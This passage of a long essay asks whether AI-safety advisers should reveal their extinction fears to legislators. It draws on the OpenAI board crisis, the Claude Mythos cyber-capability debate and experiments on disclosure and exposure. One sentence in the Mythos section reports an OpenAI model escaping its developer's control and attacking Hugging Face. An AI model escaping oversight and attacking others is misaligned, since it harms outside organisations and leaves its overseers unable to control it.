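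Amodei saw this danger in 2017, when he warned that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". He now supports chip controls and American leadership. The Cairo Review says his earlier warning is more pressing than ever. If each government believes that the first to build superhuman AI will dominate the other, either might attack the other's data centers to avoid losing, and China might move against Taiwan, where the best chips are made. An international safety agreement also needs China, which is unlikely to join one with a country that is trying to hold it back.

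In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute objected to the British institute's new partnership with military scientists. It thought the government was turning toward using advanced AI in defense, which brings security risks of its own. Another of Leicht's readers compared the situation to the 1950s debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists with moral objections to the tests had to accept nuclear deterrence before officials would listen to them. Other equally qualified scientists then disputed whether a ban was feasible, which weakened the treaty and the public's belief that scientists were objective.

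Hawks would have talked about a race without help from the safety movement, so an individual adviser may not make much difference. But she would be lending her credibility as a safety expert to an argument she thinks could get everyone killed.

### Claude Mythos and the charge of selling fear

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking for general release. Through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and fix flaws in their software first. Sacks said the company was using fear to sell. His complaint the previous October had been about regulatory capture, but this one was about marketing, since calling a product dangerously powerful also tells customers that it's powerful.

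That June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which distinguishes finding a software flaw from exploiting it, because an attacker has to do both. Anthropic was right about Mythos's ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and found Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Skeptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well and had caused no catastrophe. But some of them were using results from an earlier version of Mythos, and others were using tests so easy that both models nearly reached the maximum score.

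Britain's renamed AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, called the model "a step up over previous frontier models". The British government had a partnership with Anthropic, but the institute doesn't earn money from selling the model.

The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 notable organizations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Glasswing paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. In curl, which is heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was much better at this than earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", but that its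 advantage in finding flaws probably lay mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. Wiblin, whose earlier video about the model had struck critics as too alarmist, was "50/50" on the question in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*

Epoch AI expected the number of recorded flaws to keep growing, because a flaw often enters the public record some time after someone finds it. A higher count in later months would therefore be weak evidence that models were still getting better at finding flaws.

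Finding flaws helps defenders only if somebody fixes them. Epoch AI warned that if abilities like Mythos's became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks. The model's skill at exploiting flaws was a good reason for caution, so Anthropic did not invent the danger, though Sacks's criticism is fair if Anthropic exaggerated how much better Mythos was at finding them.

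In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its developer's control and attacked Hugging Face. Representative Ted Lieu, who three years earlier had not been sure that AI posed an existential threat, cited the incident when he and a Republican colleague introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. The incident involved both hacking and an AI escaping human control, two subjects that might otherwise be treated as separate.

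These events rebut the claim that AI hacking was an imaginary danger, but they don't show why anyone chose to stress it. Suppose a company that sells locks warns of a wave of burglaries, and burglaries then double. The warning was correct whether the company gave it to protect people, to sell locks or for both reasons. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from most customers is somewhat better evidence of its motives, since the company presumably gave up some sales. But restricting a product to selected organizations may also make it more attractive to everyone else.

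Likewise, if the adviser warned the legislator about hacking in 2023, he should give her credit for being right. But he still doesn't know whether she would have raised hacking with someone willing to hear about the risk of extinction.

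## Did the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 create the suspicion?

The legislator may have first heard of effective altruism in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed its chief executive and then struggled to explain why. Some commentators think that week made Silicon Valley wary of the people who warn about AI. The directors gave a brief reason for a drastic decision, with almost no evidence, and other people guessed at the rest. Unlike the adviser, the directors had not replaced a frightening argument with a familiar one.

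### Five days in November

On Friday, November 17, OpenAI (2023) announced that Sam Altman was leaving because the board had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The announcement gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Greg Brockman, Altman's second-in-command, lost his position as board chairman.

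*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reconstructs the weekend from court exhibits. On Sunday the board issued another statement, again without examples, that blamed Altman's "lack of transparency" and called its decision the only way to defend OpenAI's mission. The board then replaced Murati with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion, offered to hire OpenAI's employees to work under Altman, and more than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, although she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, despite having voted to dismiss Altman.

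Altman was back in less than five days. Of the four directors who had voted against him, Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats, and Adam D'Angelo, a founder of the website Quora, stayed.

### The directors and their power

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it restructured to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. Most directors were independent and held no shares. Farrow and Marantz (2026) explain in their *New Yorker* investigation, *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, that the board had to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success, "or even its survival". The board had six members in November 2023, so the other four could outvote Altman and Brockman without asking Microsoft.

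Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) reported that three of the four had "deep ties" to effective altruism. Toner was director of strategy at CSET and had previously worked for Open Philanthropy, CSET's main funder. McCauley was a scientist at RAND and sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions. Both were also on the board of GovAI. D'Angelo had worked with Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company. *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* questioned whether D'Angelo's connection to Moskovitz amounted to a deep tie, and it seems like weak evidence of anyone's beliefs.

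In September 2023, OpenAI told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists". Effective altruism has no official list of members, so the statement may have been defensible. But people who read about Toner's and McCauley's jobs two months later could easily conclude that OpenAI had been hiding something.

### The motives that other people supplied

Altman's supporters soon called the dismissal a coup. McCauley later testified that directors had heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to say "There's been an evil coup", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist who was advising Altman, has insisted that rogue effective altruists were responsible. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, suggested "effective-altruism craziness" to Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Fortune (2023) reported that the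 investor Marc Andreessen reposted a thread attacking "Doomer people" and that Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote of an "EA, decel, AI safety coup". (A "decel" is someone who wants to slow technology down.)

Lehane was trying to get Altman his job back, so it suited him for people to think that the directors were fanatics rather than that Altman had lied to them. The others had less obvious reasons to say this, and may have been guessing.

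Another theory was that OpenAI had made a technical breakthrough that frightened the board. Toner later disputed this.

The investor Vinod Khosla wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" could have delayed enormous benefits, such as free doctors for everyone. Others accused the directors of being willing to destroy the company, and a remark by Toner seemed to support the accusation. In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner replied that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission.

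Her statement follows from the duty the founders had given the board, though it sounds fanatical. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but he didn't think this was such a case. The directors don't seem to have planned to wreck the company. Sutskever hadn't expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal, and a law firm later found that the board hadn't expected its actions to destabilize OpenAI.

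### The reasons that emerged later

A committee of OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's firing. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the firing resulted from a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board. It also found that the original announcement had described the board's reasons accurately, that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

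OpenAI did not release the full report, as Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* pointed out. Farrow and Marantz report that, after close conversations with Altman, OpenAI chose the two new directors who would oversee the inquiry. Altman had texted Nadella a plan in which one of them, Bret Taylor, "handles the investigation". This is a good reason to be wary of the summary's conclusions about Altman's conduct. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to deny that the dispute was about safety. But people who had opposed Altman gave similar accounts of the board's motives.

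In a May 2024 podcast, Toner said that for years Altman had withheld information and misrepresented what was happening at the company, "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). She said the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. A second Fortune article (2024) reported her claims that Altman had not told the board he owned OpenAI's startup fund and had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes.

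In his deposition, Sutskever described a 52-page memo he had sent to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it in a form that would disappear because he worried about leaks. He did not show it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions about removing him, he would "find a way to make them disappear". Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked her stories with the other people involved. He had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it wasn't feasible until a series of departures left a board whose majority was not obviously friendly to Altman. So the people who called it a coup were right that it was planned in secret, even if they were wrong about the reason.

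More evidence came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for the board (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). Toner described a pattern of behavior rather than a single cause (Fortune, 2026). McCauley said the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

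The jury decided that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits of his complaint, according to Fortune (2026). We therefore can't tell from the verdict whether the directors' accusations against Altman were true.

### How much safety had to do with it

Some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety. Murati testified under oath, Futurism reported, that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the company's internal safety board. Sutskever's memo made a similar accusation, though he admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* described the release of GPT-4 in India as another warning sign for the directors.

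This is compatible with WilmerHale's finding. An airline's directors might be slower to dismiss a chief executive who exaggerates ticket sales than one who misreports engine inspections. If they dismissed the second one, it would be for lying, even if they had no particular reason to think a plane was about to crash. They would be unable to overlook the lie because it concerned safety.

OpenAI's directors seem to have reasoned this way. Farrow and Marantz report that Toner and McCauley thought Altman's role entrusted him with humanity's future, and they didn't trust him with it. Sutskever told another director that he didn't think Altman was the right person to have "his finger on the button". According to the radio station 97.9 WEVE, Sutskever said at the trial that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AI that could match human abilities.

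Murati testified that her concerns were "completely management related". This is hard to reconcile with a remark she reportedly made to staff in 2023, that she didn't feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI" (Fortune, 2025, citing the *Atlantic*). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Even if she had larger worries, she was an executive who later campaigned for Altman's return, so she is unlikely to have been part of an effective altruist plot.

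There is some evidence for a less flattering explanation. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever recalled, praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board. He also testified that, the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed it, but recalled that the other directors were more supportive, Toner most of all. He didn't know which side had proposed the merger. It did not go ahead after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

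So Toner may have had personal reasons to want Altman gone, and may have preferred a more cautious company in charge. But the merger talks are poor evidence of why the board dismissed Altman, because they began afterward, when OpenAI was in trouble. If someone had proved to the directors in early November that Altman had always told them the truth, most of their known complaints would have disappeared, so his alleged dishonesty doesn't look like a pretext.

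### Was this the turning point?

People already suspected the safety movement before the crisis. Politico's investigation had appeared five weeks earlier, in October, and Andrew Ng had made his accusation against lobbyists the same month. Semafor called the OpenAI affair the movement's second major crisis in a year, after the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency fraudster who had been one of its leading figures. In September, OpenAI had denied a link to effective altruism, which suggests that the company thought such a link would look bad.

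The crisis probably did change some investors' minds. Khosla is the clearest example. At a conference the week before the dismissal, he responded to concerns about OpenAI's unusual structure by saying, "If you're talking about changing the world, who freaking cares?" Within days of the dismissal, he was writing about the directors' religion. Microsoft's president had also defended the structure before the crisis, arguing earlier in November that OpenAI's nonprofit status made it more trustworthy than Meta.

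But Khosla had invested in OpenAI, and he could have been angry with people who had endangered his investment without suspecting a hidden agenda. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had given millions to groups linked to effective altruism, also lost confidence that week. He told Semafor that the crisis showed the "fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". He doubted that such boards would work as intended, which is different from doubting their members' honesty.

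*Disaster Altruism and the Weekend Revolution at OpenAI* comes closest to calling the crisis a turning point. It says the weekend "appears to have awakened more of Silicon Valley" to a "bizarre class of people" variously known as safetyists, doomers and effective altruists. The word "more" implies that some of Silicon Valley was already aware of them. A week after the dismissal, the *Wall Street Journal* brought the story to a much larger audience with *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023), whose headline said that the movement had "fueled the blowup at OpenAI".

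There is less sign of an effect in Washington. Ted Cruz's 2024 letter was about RAND's part in the executive order, and David Sacks's accusations in 2025 were about Anthropic's influence on state laws. Neither man is on record as saying his distrust began with the board crisis. Several legislators questioned OpenAI's governance in 2024, but their doubts were about the company. In a letter that year, U.S. senators asked about its safety testing, its employment practices and whether it was keeping its promises. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, also wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices.

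Nobody seems to have surveyed investors or officials about the crisis, or counted how often journalists accused safety advocates of a hidden agenda before and after it. The recorded impressions conflict. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, complained that the media turned the affair into a corporate drama and sidelined safety. If so, many people who followed the story may have formed no opinion of safety advocates. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* blamed the "extremely rich people" who had "defanged" a nonprofit.

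The crisis therefore didn't create the suspicion, but it probably spread it among investors and technology executives, who had more at stake in OpenAI than in the funding of Senate fellows. It also gave critics a more memorable example than Politico's reporting on advisers with ties to effective altruism, because two people with such ties had helped dismiss the head of the world's best-known AI company.

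### How silence invites a motive

The phrase "not consistently candid" could mean anything from a forgotten email to fraud. Employees and investors thought such a drastic decision must have a bigger reason. They couldn't read Sutskever's memo, so they looked for that reason in what they could easily find out about the directors, such as Toner's job at CSET. Meanwhile, Altman was on the phone for more than twelve hours a day and his advisers were making his case to the public. The directors offered almost no competing account.

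The directors had some reasons for saying so little. Much of their evidence came from Murati, who did not want to be publicly associated with it. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to make the decision look legitimate, but did not see that she could do this herself by telling employees what she had told the directors. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". But the board also made mistakes. Semafor cited an early report that the board had not thought it needed lawyers or communications professionals, and Sutskever thought the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced.

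A fuller explanation might not have saved the board. Khosla believes that the best companies are led by their founders, so a list of Altman's lies might not have persuaded him. Some employees also wanted Altman back for reasons that had little to do with what he had done. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

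But the silence made it easier to believe the worst of the directors. This should worry the adviser, because they had stated their main reason and held back only the evidence for it, whereas she held back her main reason. If the legislator finds her interest in AI oddly intense for someone who talks only about bioweapons, he may look for an explanation before he reads one in a newspaper. He might guess that she works for Anthropic's investors, which would be worse for her than the truth. The *E* in her calculation, the trust she would lose through exposure, can therefore include trust lost over motives she never had.

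A later explanation may not undo the suspicion. Toner waited six months to give her examples, and by then Altman had been back in charge for almost as long. Even after WilmerHale's review attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust, an industry analyst told CIO Dive that the old board may have been "driven by esoteric agendas".

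## What experiments say about hidden and disclosed motives

OpenAI's directors said little about why they had dismissed Altman, so other people attributed motives to them. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied this habit for decades, mostly by watching how people react to salespeople, companies and politicians. Their experiments show when people start to wonder about a speaker's motives, and give some idea of whether the adviser would lose more trust by having her motives exposed or by disclosing them first. They can't predict how a particular legislator would treat her.

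### When a listener starts to wonder

Much of this work builds on *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994), which proposes that people learn from a lifetime of sales pitches what persuaders want and how they try to get it. When people notice that someone is trying to persuade them, they use this knowledge to judge both the message and the person, so the same remark can take on a different meaning. Suppose the adviser tells the legislator that students used a chatbot to find out how to start a pandemic, and he takes this as information about chatbots. If he later decides that she chose the story because it frightens people like him, he will treat it as information about her.

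*Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) examines encounters between shoppers and salespeople who might have had an ulterior motive for being pleasant. Whether people suspected the salesperson depended on how easily the motive came to mind and how much attention they could spare. Both shoppers and onlookers noticed an obvious motive, but when it was less obvious, shoppers who were busy with the conversation thought the salesperson more sincere than onlookers did.

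A legislator trying to follow a briefing on an unfamiliar subject is rather like the busy shopper. When he reads the newspaper article suggesting a motive some months later, he is more like the onlooker. So the adviser can seem sincere in the meeting and calculating afterward, even though the legislator has learned nothing new about bioweapons. This fits poorly with Nate Soares's warning that the adviser's argument would sound slightly "off" at the time.

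Listeners also differ in how readily they suspect manipulation. *Vigilant Against Manipulation* reports experiments comparing people who focus on avoiding losses with people who focus on making gains. The two groups judged brands similarly when the intent to manipulate was very obvious or not noticeable, but the loss-focused group was more vigilant when the intent was only somewhat noticeable. When the researchers first made the gain-focused group suspicious, it reacted much as the loss-focused group did. A newspaper article about a network of funded advisers could have the same effect on normally trusting legislators.

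### Speaking against expectation

People find a speaker more convincing when she seems to have nothing to gain. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human* describes a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and colleagues in which a criminal who argued for stronger law enforcement was very persuasive. In 1978 Eagly, Wood and Chaiken tested a related idea with a speaker who argued for protecting the environment. He was more persuasive when participants had been told that he had a pro-business background or was addressing a pro-business audience, which made his position surprising. When he said what his audience presumably wanted to hear, participants were more likely to think he was tailoring his message to his listeners.

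AI executives who warn that their own products might kill everyone should benefit from this effect, because companies rarely say such things about what they sell. They lose that benefit if people believe the warning is meant to win regulation that favors their companies. An accusation of regulatory capture is therefore damaging even when the evidence for it is thin.

The adviser could also benefit from telling the legislator something inconvenient for her own argument. If she mentioned that the two controlled studies published in early 2024 had found no significant uplift from chatbots, he would have more reason to believe her when she said that later studies had found some.

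### Self-interest that a company admits

In *When Is Honesty The Best Policy?*, Grier and Forehand proposed that customers resent a company for profiting from its good deeds only when this selfish motive conflicts with the motive the company states. In their experiment, published in 2003, they varied how obvious the benefit to the company was and what motive the company gave. People thought worst of the company when it claimed to be acting purely for the public even though it obviously benefited.

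*The Perception of Deception*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes a study of 160 students at a West Coast university. The students perceived deception only when they heard about a company's altruistic goals without hearing about its profit-seeking ones. Most of the skeptics had thought about the company's profits before hearing its statement.

This suggests that the adviser should tell the legislator where her funding comes from, particularly if he is likely to find out. It is weaker evidence that she should tell him about her fear of extinction. A company that admits it wants profits only confirms what its customers already assumed, but her admission might surprise the legislator and make him doubt her judgment.

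### Front groups before and after exposure

*The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) reports the experiment closest to a newspaper investigation. It used three real organizations with corporate sponsors and reassuring names, such as the National Wetlands Coalition, which opposed federal limits on developing wetlands. The 204 participants were students at three Midwestern universities who favored government action on the relevant issue. They rated one of the groups, read a press release from it two weeks later, and a week after that read a news story that exposed its aims and named a sponsor, such as ExxonMobil.

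On a seven-point scale, the groups' average credibility rating was 4.78 at the start, 5.15 after the press release and 4.18 after the exposure. The campaign therefore raised a group's rating by 0.37 points on average, but exposure left it 0.60 points below where it began. The sponsors' credibility also ended below its starting level, falling from 5.15 to 4.63. These figures imply that a group that cared only about its own credibility would do better on average by running a disguised campaign than by keeping quiet if the chance of exposure was below about 38%.

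Support for government action fell from 5.57 to 5.31 after the press release and recovered to 5.52 after the exposure. The exposure therefore undid most of the campaign's effect, but it didn't make the students more hostile to the group's position than they had been at first. If the legislator reacts the same way, he will return to his old opinion of bioweapons and think less of the adviser.

Pfau and colleagues also warned 116 of the students in advance that groups with misleading names would try to influence them. After the press release, support for government action averaged 5.45 among these students and 5.13 among the rest. But the warning did not significantly change what they thought of the groups. Andrew Ng gave readers a similar warning in his 2026 letter about message testing. If it works in the same way, it will make the messages he warned about a little less persuasive, whether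 or not their senders are sincere.

The adviser will probably lose less than these groups did, at least if she believes what she said about bioweapons. The groups' names suggested nearly the opposite of what they wanted, which is worse than leaving out a larger worry. The students also had to read the story that exposed the groups, while many legislators would never see such a story. Pfau and colleagues acknowledge that students have unstable opinions and that the experiment made them pay unusual attention, so the effects may be smaller elsewhere.

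### Telling him before someone else does

Suppose the adviser has already given her talk about bioweapons and is considering whether to tell the legislator the rest. Researchers call it "stealing thunder" when someone reveals damaging information about herself before anyone else can. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with exposure by a third party. In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician who opposed corruption but whose team had accepted a prohibited donation. In some versions an oversight committee revealed the donation, and in others the politician did. He had returned the money in every version.

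On a nine-point scale, students rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 when the committee exposed him and 4.75 when he confessed. The rating rose to 5.63 when he also explained his confession by saying that he didn't want to break the public's trust and that dishonesty was unjust. An account of how his team had discovered the problem helped about as much.

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues then combined this experiment with five others, some of which had not shown every effect on their own. The six experiments had 1,573 participants, all undergraduates in Canada or Spain, and some of the experiments were about a doctor who had neglected a patient. Confession still earned more trust than exposure, but the effect was small. The correlation was 0.13, so who revealed the wrongdoing accounted for less than 2% of the variation in trust. The adviser would probably do better to be the one who tells the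 legislator, and to say why she is telling him, but she shouldn't expect this to repair most of the damage.

Other studies have found that the benefit of confessing depends on circumstances. In *Softening the blow* (2013), confessing was better than exposure by a third party only for companies that already had a poor reputation. *Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that confessing worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the company's message was meant to persuade them. This is a problem for an adviser, because a legislator knows that people come to his office to persuade him.

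Timing may matter as well, since a confession would plausibly count for less if the person was about to be exposed anyway. In *Applicants with a Tarnished Past*, job applicants who admitted to past wrongdoing that was unlikely to come out earned more trust than applicants who blamed others when discovery was imminent. The two groups differed in both what they said and when they said it, so this result can't isolate the effect of timing.

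### Refusing to answer

Leslie John, Kate Barasz and Michael Norton tested a different kind of concealment in 2016 by asking people to choose between someone who admitted something bad and someone who wouldn't answer. In one version, two job candidates were asked for their grades. One admitted to an F, the worst possible grade, and the other gave no answer. PBS reported that 89% of the time, participants chose the candidate who admitted to the F. They thought both had probably failed, but they had less trust in the one who didn't answer. John told the Harvard Gazette (2016) that people made the same choice about whom to date, although the person who withheld answers could be no worse than the other and might well be better. She also warned against concluding that everyone should reveal their darkest secrets.

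These participants could see that someone had declined to answer a question. The legislator in the usual example never asked about extinction, so he didn't notice that anything had been left out. The result applies better to an adviser who changes the subject when a senator asks how likely AI is to kill everyone. She would probably be wiser to answer the question, even if the answer is unwelcome.

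Even then, admitting something bad doesn't always earn more trust than silence. In *Natural and Strategic Generosity as Signals of Trustworthiness*, some participants first chose whether to be generous or mean to a stranger, and others then decided whether to trust them with money. People who confessed to being mean were trusted no more than people who said nothing, because the confession was itself a good reason not to trust them with money. The least trusted were those who revealed that they had been mean even though they knew from the start that someone would later decide whether to trust them. A legislator who thinks only cranks fear extinction may also treat admitting that fear as a reason for distrust, even though the fear isn't misconduct.

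### When openness loses trust

Several recent experiments have found that openness can itself reduce trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people on what happens when someone admits to using AI at work. According to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the admission was worded more gently, such as by saying that a human had checked the work, and when people already knew about the AI.

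Schilke and Reimann found that, among people who used AI, those who kept quiet and were not found out kept the most trust, those who admitted it had less, and those whom others exposed had the least. In an article published by the University of Arizona, they wrote that "the cover-up may be worse than the crime". The adviser faces the same gamble, although using a chatbot to write an advertisement is very different from fearing that AI will kill everyone.

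The amount of detail may also matter, but the evidence conflicts. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) showed 40 people news articles with no notice about AI use, a one-line notice or a detailed one. The detailed notices lowered trust and subscriptions, while the one-line notices did about as well as no notice. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who confessed in more detail had better reputations than those who confessed in less. Forty people is too few to show that a one-line notice does no harm, but the result somewhat supports Soares's advice to state the belief briefly.

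*Lying increases trust in science* (2025) argues that openness can also reduce trust in science when the news is bad, because much of the public idealizes scientists. Despite its title, the paper recommends teaching people that science is fallible, not lying to them. Ripamonti's thesis on government transparency, which includes a systematic review, begins from the observation that transparency sometimes strengthens citizens' trust, sometimes weakens it and sometimes appears to have no effect.

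### When disclosure makes advice worse

All these experiments measured trust, but the legislator also needs good advice. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) showed that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Participants estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive than when they could keep it secret, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

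Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers who have disclosed a conflict of interest feel morally free to exaggerate, and also expect listeners to discount what they say. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) tested both explanations further. For example, an adviser who says at the start that Open Philanthropy pays her salary may feel she has done her duty and then describe the danger of bioweapons a little more vividly than the evidence allows.

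Other laboratory studies have found disclosure more helpful. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) argue that these studies often make it unrealistically clear that the person disclosing the conflict is lying on purpose. A real adviser usually believes what she says, so a legislator can't tell how much to discount her advice, and she may not know either.

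Advisers may also misjudge how their funding looks. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* cites research in which doctors thought gifts from drug companies were less influential and more acceptable than patients did. Patients who believed doctors took such gifts trusted doctors significantly less. RAND and CSET may have been sincere when they said donors had no influence on their findings, but they may still have underestimated how much a legislator would care about the funding.

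### The break-even chance of exposure

The earlier comparison of *p* × *E* with *C* left out two costs. The adviser may lose some trust immediately even if she mentions only bioweapons, because some legislators will find that alarmist too. And if she is candid, critics may still accuse her of a hidden agenda, as David Sacks did after Jack Clark's essay. Moderated framing costs her less trust than candor when

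*M* + *pL* < *C* + *A*

*M* is the trust she loses immediately despite her moderation, and *p* is the chance of exposure. *L*, the *E* of the simpler comparison, is the further trust she loses if exposure happens. *C* is the immediate loss from candor, and *A* is the loss she should expect from hidden-agenda charges that she would face even after being candid. Rearranging gives the break-even chance of exposure:

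*p* = (*C* + *A* − *M*) / *L*

Moderated framing loses less trust than candor only when the chance is below this level. The numbers in this table are illustrative, with 100 points representing the legislator's complete trust.

| Illustrative case | *M* | *L* | *C* | *A* | Break-even *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 5 | 40 | 20 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Critics attack candid speakers too | 5 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 0.5 |
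| Exposure does twice the damage | 5 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Fear of extinction is easier to admit | 5 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0.125 |

With the starting figures, moderated framing loses 5 points plus 40 times the chance of exposure, and candor loses 20 points. The losses are equal when the chance of exposure is 37.5%. The front-group experiment implied a similar figure, 38%, but the match is a coincidence because the experiment compared a disguised campaign with silence, not with candor.

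The last row matters most for an adviser today. If *C* has halved since 2023 because more people take the risk of extinction seriously, the chance of exposure she can accept falls by two thirds. Attacks on candid speakers raise it. If *A* rose to 25 and the other starting figures stayed the same, candor would lose her 45 points, as much as moderated framing would if it were certain to be exposed.

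The relevant *p* is also the chance of exposure over her whole career in Washington, not just the week after the meeting. If she has an independent 10% chance of exposure each year, the total chance is 34% after four years and 41% after five. With the starting figures, moderated framing would be the better choice if she expected to leave after four years, but not if she meant to stay longer.

She can also own up after the first meeting. Suppose she would lose 25 points by doing so and 40 if she were exposed. The initial 5 points are lost either way, so she should own up if she thinks the chance of exposure is above 25/40, or 62.5%. She would then have lost 30 points in total, compared with 20 if she had been candid from the start.

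The experiments are better evidence for the order of these losses than for their size. Schilke and Reimann found that exposure did more damage than disclosure, which suggests that *L* is larger than *C*, but the break-even chance depends on how much larger. Pfau and colleagues found that a disguised campaign raised a group's credibility until it was exposed, so *M* could even be negative. Experiments can't be used to estimate *p*, which depends on how many people know what the adviser believes and whether any of them talks to reporters.

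The formula also includes only the adviser's own loss. The break-even chance would be lower if her moderation or its exposure harmed other people in AI safety, and higher if blunt people harmed moderates.

### The comparison that is missing

Most of these studies tested students or online volunteers who were judging brands, salespeople or invented characters. In *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, Isaac and Calder (2025) still define persuasion knowledge in terms of consumers and marketers, although they say the concept has inspired research in many other fields. A student loses nothing by distrusting an imaginary politician, but a legislator may forgive an adviser's hidden motive because she is the only person in his office who understands AI and he may need her next week. He may instead be harsher than the students were, because he voted on her advice.

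Few experiments directly compare candor from the start with moderation that is later exposed. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues compared exposure with a later confession, and Pfau and colleagues had no group of students who learned about the sponsor at the beginning. Schilke and Reimann came closer, but they studied the use of AI at work. The trials of messages about AI risk measured what moves people to act but did not expose the writers' motives.

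A direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could give congressional staffers one of two briefings on AI and bioweapons: a candid one that includes the writer's fear of extinction, or a shorter one that leaves it out. Half of each group would then read a newspaper article about the writer's beliefs and her funder. Responses from staffers who read only the short briefing would give an estimate of *M*, and responses from those who read only the candid briefing would give an estimate of *C*. The article's effect on readers of the short briefing would be *L*. Its effect on readers of the candid briefing, multiplied by the chance that such an article appears, would be *A*. Without a test like this, the best evidence comes from real exposures, such as the leak of the intelligent-design movement's Wedge Document.

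## What happened to intelligent design after the Wedge Document leaked

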